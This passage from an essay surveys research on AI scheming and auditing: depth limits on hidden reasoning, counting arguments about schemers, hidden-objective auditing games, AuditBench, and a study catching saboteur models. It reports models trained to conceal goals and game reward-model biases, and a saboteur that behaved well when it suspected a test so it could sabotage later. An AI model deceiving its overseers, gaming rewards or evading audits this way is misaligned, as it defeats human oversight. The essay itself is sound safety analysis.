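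The argument therefore depends on tasks that have no such shortcut. Complexity theorists have shown that circuits of limited depth can compute anything that a transformer of limited depth can compute without a chain of thought. Under widely believed conjectures, a computer can solve some problems in a reasonable number of steps that a shallow circuit cannot solve. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. But these results describe how the required depth grows with the size of a problem, and do not identify a particular plan that is too long for a circuit with a depth of 11,662.

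Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies the formula to an invented model with L = 60, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072.

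| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Standard | 5,160 |
| Twice as wide | 5,400 |
| Every layer runs twice before the model writes a token | 10,320 |
| The model feeds its internal state back to itself 1,000 times instead of writing | 5,160,000 |

Making a model wider barely changes its depth, but feeding back its internal state, a technique called latent reasoning, changes it enormously. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 in open-weight models with a text chain of thought. They argue that developers should report a model's depth, partly because developers can calculate it before deciding whether to train the model.

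Depth is an imperfect measure. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro both have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning in Kimi's case but attribute DeepSeek's figure to a flaw in their definition, because it comes from a long series of very small calculations. Outsiders can't calculate the depth of a secret architecture. When people raised concerns about the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist said that its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The public has to take that on trust, even though depth is a fact about the model's form.

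The depth limit guarantees that a model must write something down during a long enough calculation, but not that anyone will understand it. Sheffield and colleagues count text as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, even if later training makes it illegible. That rule depends on how the model was trained as well as on its architecture. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter for a Google model that revises its text over many passes. The model's depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the intermediate text counts as interpretable, and 28.6 times if it does not.

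The limit also doesn't determine how much of the available depth a trained model uses, or for what. A depth of several thousand may be enough to recognise that a question looks like a test and choose the answer the developers want.

### Would training usually produce a schemer?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as a model that tries to do well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He considers a model somewhat more capable than a human, with coherent goals and an understanding of its own situation, that developers have trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. He estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that such a model would be scheming. Since the architecture permits both schemers and non-schemers, this is a claim about which weights training tends to produce.

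One of the main reasons for the estimate is a counting argument. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting coins or getting reward. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these could give it a reason to behave well until it has more power. Many more goals therefore produce a schemer than produce good performance without scheming.

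In what Carlsmith calls the strict version, this is enough to conclude that training will probably produce a schemer. The strict version treats all the possible models as equally likely, which Carlsmith doubts. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, in which the variety of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take it seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits this version is informal and unprincipled.

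Carlsmith also shows how quickly training could overcome a large numerical advantage. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Then 100 steps would offset the advantage, and a large model may train for more than a million. But this works only if training favours non-schemers. If a schemer and a non-schemer produce equally good answers, the training loss doesn't favour either. Carlsmith hopes that training will favour non-schemers because a schemer has to spend some of its computation on working out when to behave. Nobody has measured how much computation this takes in a model of the kind Carlsmith describes.

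Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Far more functions fit a set of training examples and fail on new ones than fit both, so by the same reasoning, neural networks should almost always fail on new examples. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function chosen at random from those that fit the examples would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new sum right, but the network generalised to new sums.

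Another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe shows that networks can represent the bad functions. Researchers rewarded networks for failing on new examples and found weights that classified the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test set. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, reached 98.5 per cent on the test set. The bad solutions were often close to the good one, but gradient descent did not reach them.

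The result refutes the strict counting argument, because gradient descent does not sample at random from the functions that fit the training data. The same is true of the two-weight model, where training from (0, 0) always stops at the same pair of weights.

There is also a problem with the counting itself. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares it to a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is:

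- 1/3 if "random" means choosing two points on the edge
- 1/2 if it means choosing a point along a radius and drawing the line at right angles to it
- 1/4 if it means choosing the line's midpoint anywhere inside the circle.

All three methods treat some set of possibilities as equally likely. Someone who counts an AI's possible goals must also choose which possibilities to treat this way, and no fact about the AI settles that choice. A commenter objected that human-friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable set. The post's author replied that most possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution readily gives animals legs. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still accepts that counting provides some evidence.

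Belrose and Pope's parody does not support an estimate as low as theirs, which puts the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. (Their estimate is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because he assumes a model that already has coherent goals and understands its situation.) As Steven Byrnes objects in a comment on their essay, a network that generalises gives good answers to new questions of a familiar kind, but so would a schemer, because it could lose power by failing the test. He argues that almost any goal is compatible with good performance in training if the model can scheme for it. Another commenter pointed out that a small change to the CoinRun training levels was enough to correct the agent's goal, although many strange goals would also have fitted the new levels. Byrnes thinks this is weak evidence about scheming because the CoinRun agents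 were far too simple to scheme.

To argue that training actively avoids schemers, Belrose and Pope need facts about the biases of gradient descent. They briefly offer two:

- Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would find long chains of scheming logic hard to carry out.
- Networks prefer functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape.

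Both claims may be true of networks in general without ruling out scheming. A model with a chain of thought can reason at length in text, and fine-tuning has already changed models' behaviour sharply. For example, a fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when asked for a Python string.

Carlsmith's side has the same gap. The hazy argument has force only while nobody knows which goals gradient descent favours, and it also assumes that scheming is a good strategy for most goals. Carlsmith doubts this too, because training might keep changing a schemer's goals even while it behaves well. Theory doesn't yet fill the gap. The neural tangent kernel gives an exact account only of infinitely wide networks, which do not learn features, let alone goals. Experiments on emergent misalignment measure something closer to character, and their results have varied with model size and even random seed.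 Carlsmith calls the 25 per cent figure a subjective probability, and on present evidence the 0.1 per cent figure is best read the same way.

### The model with a planted objective

Even an accurate probability of scheming would not establish whether one particular model schemes. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective that the company knew a model had. Researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of doing what people wanted. The training described 52 invented biases in those reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The researchers then trained the model to conceal its objective when asked about it.

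Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The experiment does not establish that reading the weights made the difference, since every team with the weights also had the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the data. That is easy to believe, because the data included documents describing the biases, and an investigator who found one had something close to a written statement of the objective. If a model acquired a hidden objective by accident, there would probably be no such document.

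Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives a better idea of what each source of knowledge contributes. It reports on AI agents that attempted the same investigation on the same kind of model, using tools to chat with it, search its training data and examine its internal features. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it 42 per cent. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. The researchers had developed the agents on this model, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

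Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3. They trained it to exploit 46 of the biases, and it also exploited five others that were only described in its training text. This is evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

They then tried to expose the objective through behaviour. Anthropic's original model revealed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples when researchers made it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4 per cent when they asked it to continue a third-person description of the assistant. In the replication, both methods almost never worked after the model had learned to conceal its objective.

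A sparse autoencoder was more promising. One feature was active when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding pointless decimal places, and also when it processed the documents about the biases. But the feature normally responded to technical subjects such as chemistry. The researchers already knew the model's objective when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped someone who did not.

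### Could tests of behaviour be enough?

Reading a model's internals is not always the better method. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The table gives the share of investigations in which at least one guess was right.

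| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Another model writes varied conversations for the target to continue as the user | 53.2% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the target's own replies | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

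The three best tools overall used only the target's outputs. Internal tools helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to investigate, but little or not at all with the harder ones. Part of the problem was the investigator, a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that sometimes used a tool too little or failed to work out what its evidence meant. The results therefore show what this agent could do with the tools, and a skilled person might do better with the internal ones. Still, the results count against the view that access to the weights automatically makes an investigation more successful. Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42 per cent of investigations, despite having ten guesses.

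Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher had two hours to tell these from two harmless versions, using about 2,100 conversations generated by an automated auditor. The researcher classified all five correctly and was more than 97 per cent confident about each saboteur. The automated auditor's own summaries and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

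Those models did not try to hide from the audit. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a saboteur that recognised a test might behave well until its developers released it. This is a practical concern in 2026, because models often suspect they are being tested, as one of the saboteurs did during this audit. When it received an improper request, it reasoned that if the request was a test, refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later, and it refused. The refusal alone would have looked like good behaviour, but the researcher could also read the model's reasoning, which mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage, and found other conversations in which the same model openly did harm.

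How much good test results show depends on how closely the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model behaves well in 2,100 independent tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet. One could then be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.14 per cent of those situations (3 divided by 2,100), which would still allow up to about 1,400 failures in a million conversations. If the model can tell a test from real use, the tests are not a random sample of the situations it will meet, so the calculation gives no limit on failures, however many tests of the same kind are run.

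Behavioural tests therefore cannot fully replace knowledge of content for a model that might be hiding something. They often find hidden behaviour better than current internal tools do, but a test that finds nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Internal methods have a similar problem, because researchers usually examine a model's activations on prompts they have chosen. But internal methods have an advantage, because the weights are the same in a test and in real use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its activations must carry that information, and researchers have a chance of finding it.

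### Grown, or a white box?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and so do not know what they have made. This describes a model's learned content fairly well. It fits the algorithmic form less well, because engineers choose the architecture, the loss and much of the data, and can prove things about the resulting model, such as a limit on its depth.

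Yudkowsky and Soares need more than this, however. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes their argument, describes their central thesis as the claim that training methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours, which will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. That is a claim about what training tends to produce, and ignorance of a model's content can't establish it, because someone who doesn't know a model's preferences can't tell whether they are terrible. The book's website says an AI would pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training." This is a counting argument, and it needs the same missing facts about the biases of training.

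Ignorance does support the weaker conclusion that a company cannot credibly assure the public its model is safe if it does not know what the model has learned. That may justify caution, but it does not justify the claim in the book's title.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who reject the counting argument, had earlier argued for optimism in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They call neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every weight, which nobody can do with the connections in a human brain. Steven Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that developers can have this access without understanding the network, though Byrnes considered this one of the less important disagreements. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* likewise describes a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them. It treats access as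 a reason for hope, but doubts that interpretability research, which is progressing slowly, will close the gap in time.

Byrnes would be right if "white box" meant that people could see what a model had learned. Belrose and Pope's better answer is that control may not require understanding. Gradient descent uses access to a model's weights to adjust every one of them, whether or not anyone knows what they mean, while a parent or an employer can only reward and punish from outside.

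The two-weight model illustrates both the strength of this answer and its limit. In all of its training examples, x₁, x₂ and the correct output are equal. Suppose that it starts with weights (1, 0), so that it relies entirely on x₁, and that its developers would be unhappy with this if they knew. There are three things they could do:

- If they simply train it, nothing changes, because its answers are already perfect.
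- If they add a small penalty on large weights, training moves the weights to nearly (0.5, 0.5). The unwanted habit disappears although nobody has noticed it. However, the penalty would also have removed the habit if the developers had wanted to keep it.
- If they add an example with the input (1, 0) and the correct output 0.5, training moves the weights to exactly (0.5, 0.5). But they have to know that this is the example to add.

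Developers with access to the weights can thus change a model in any direction that their loss and examples specify, but they can't tell from that access which examples are missing. In the replication of Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, for example, the researchers trained the model not to confess. Gradient descent reduced confessions almost to zero, but the model went on exploiting the biases about as often as before. The researchers wanted this result, but developers who found a model confessing to bad behaviour and trained it until the confessions stopped might get the same result by accident.

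### How much content does a safety claim need?

Judging whether a model is safe doesn't require reading everything it has learned. Most of that content, such as where penguins live, has no bearing on whether the model deceives its developers. A claim about a hidden objective depends on a much smaller part: what objective the model pursues, whether it recognises tests, and whether its statements match what it represents internally. The successful teams in Anthropic's experiment found the objective while understanding only a tiny fraction of the model.

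Finding an objective is easier than ruling one out, though. Researchers can show that a model exploits reward models by finding one mechanism that makes it do so and confirming that changing the mechanism changes the behaviour. To show that a model has no hidden objective, they need some assurance about everything they have not interpreted, because an explanation that covers nine-tenths of the model's computation could still miss an objective in the rest. In circuit tracing, the uninterpreted part includes the correction terms.

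Other kinds of knowledge can reduce this task. If an architecture limits how far a model can plan without writing its reasoning down, investigators can look for long plans in its text and search the weights only for short ones. If they know the training data, they can start with the objectives it might have encouraged, as the teams in the experiment did. Neither shortcut is conclusive, but a company could make a reasonable safety case from several partial sources of knowledge if they don't all fail in the same circumstances. Behavioural tests and a readable chain of thought, for example, might both fail if a model recognised the test and had also learned to disguise its reasoning.

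The size of the relevant content also depends on what a goal is. Carlsmith notes that in some discussions of scheming, a model is assumed to have a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that pursues whatever goal is in it. If models were like that, reading the slot might be enough. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a design, because keeping machinery that could serve any goal is inefficient. They think a model learns many habits that are triggered by different situations, and that its "goal" is people's description of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, a single hidden objective is less likely, but there may also be no single place to look for a model's goal.

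They give the example of a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans and a second network picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. An investigator who read the second network correctly might conclude that the system's goal was to avoid lawsuits, but the system's behaviour would also depend on which plans the language model proposed. With enough proposals to choose from, the system might pick a plan that the second network wrongly rated as low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never perform any surgery. To predict this, as well as reading the second network correctly, the investigator would need to know how it responds to unusual plans and which plans the language model is likely to propose.
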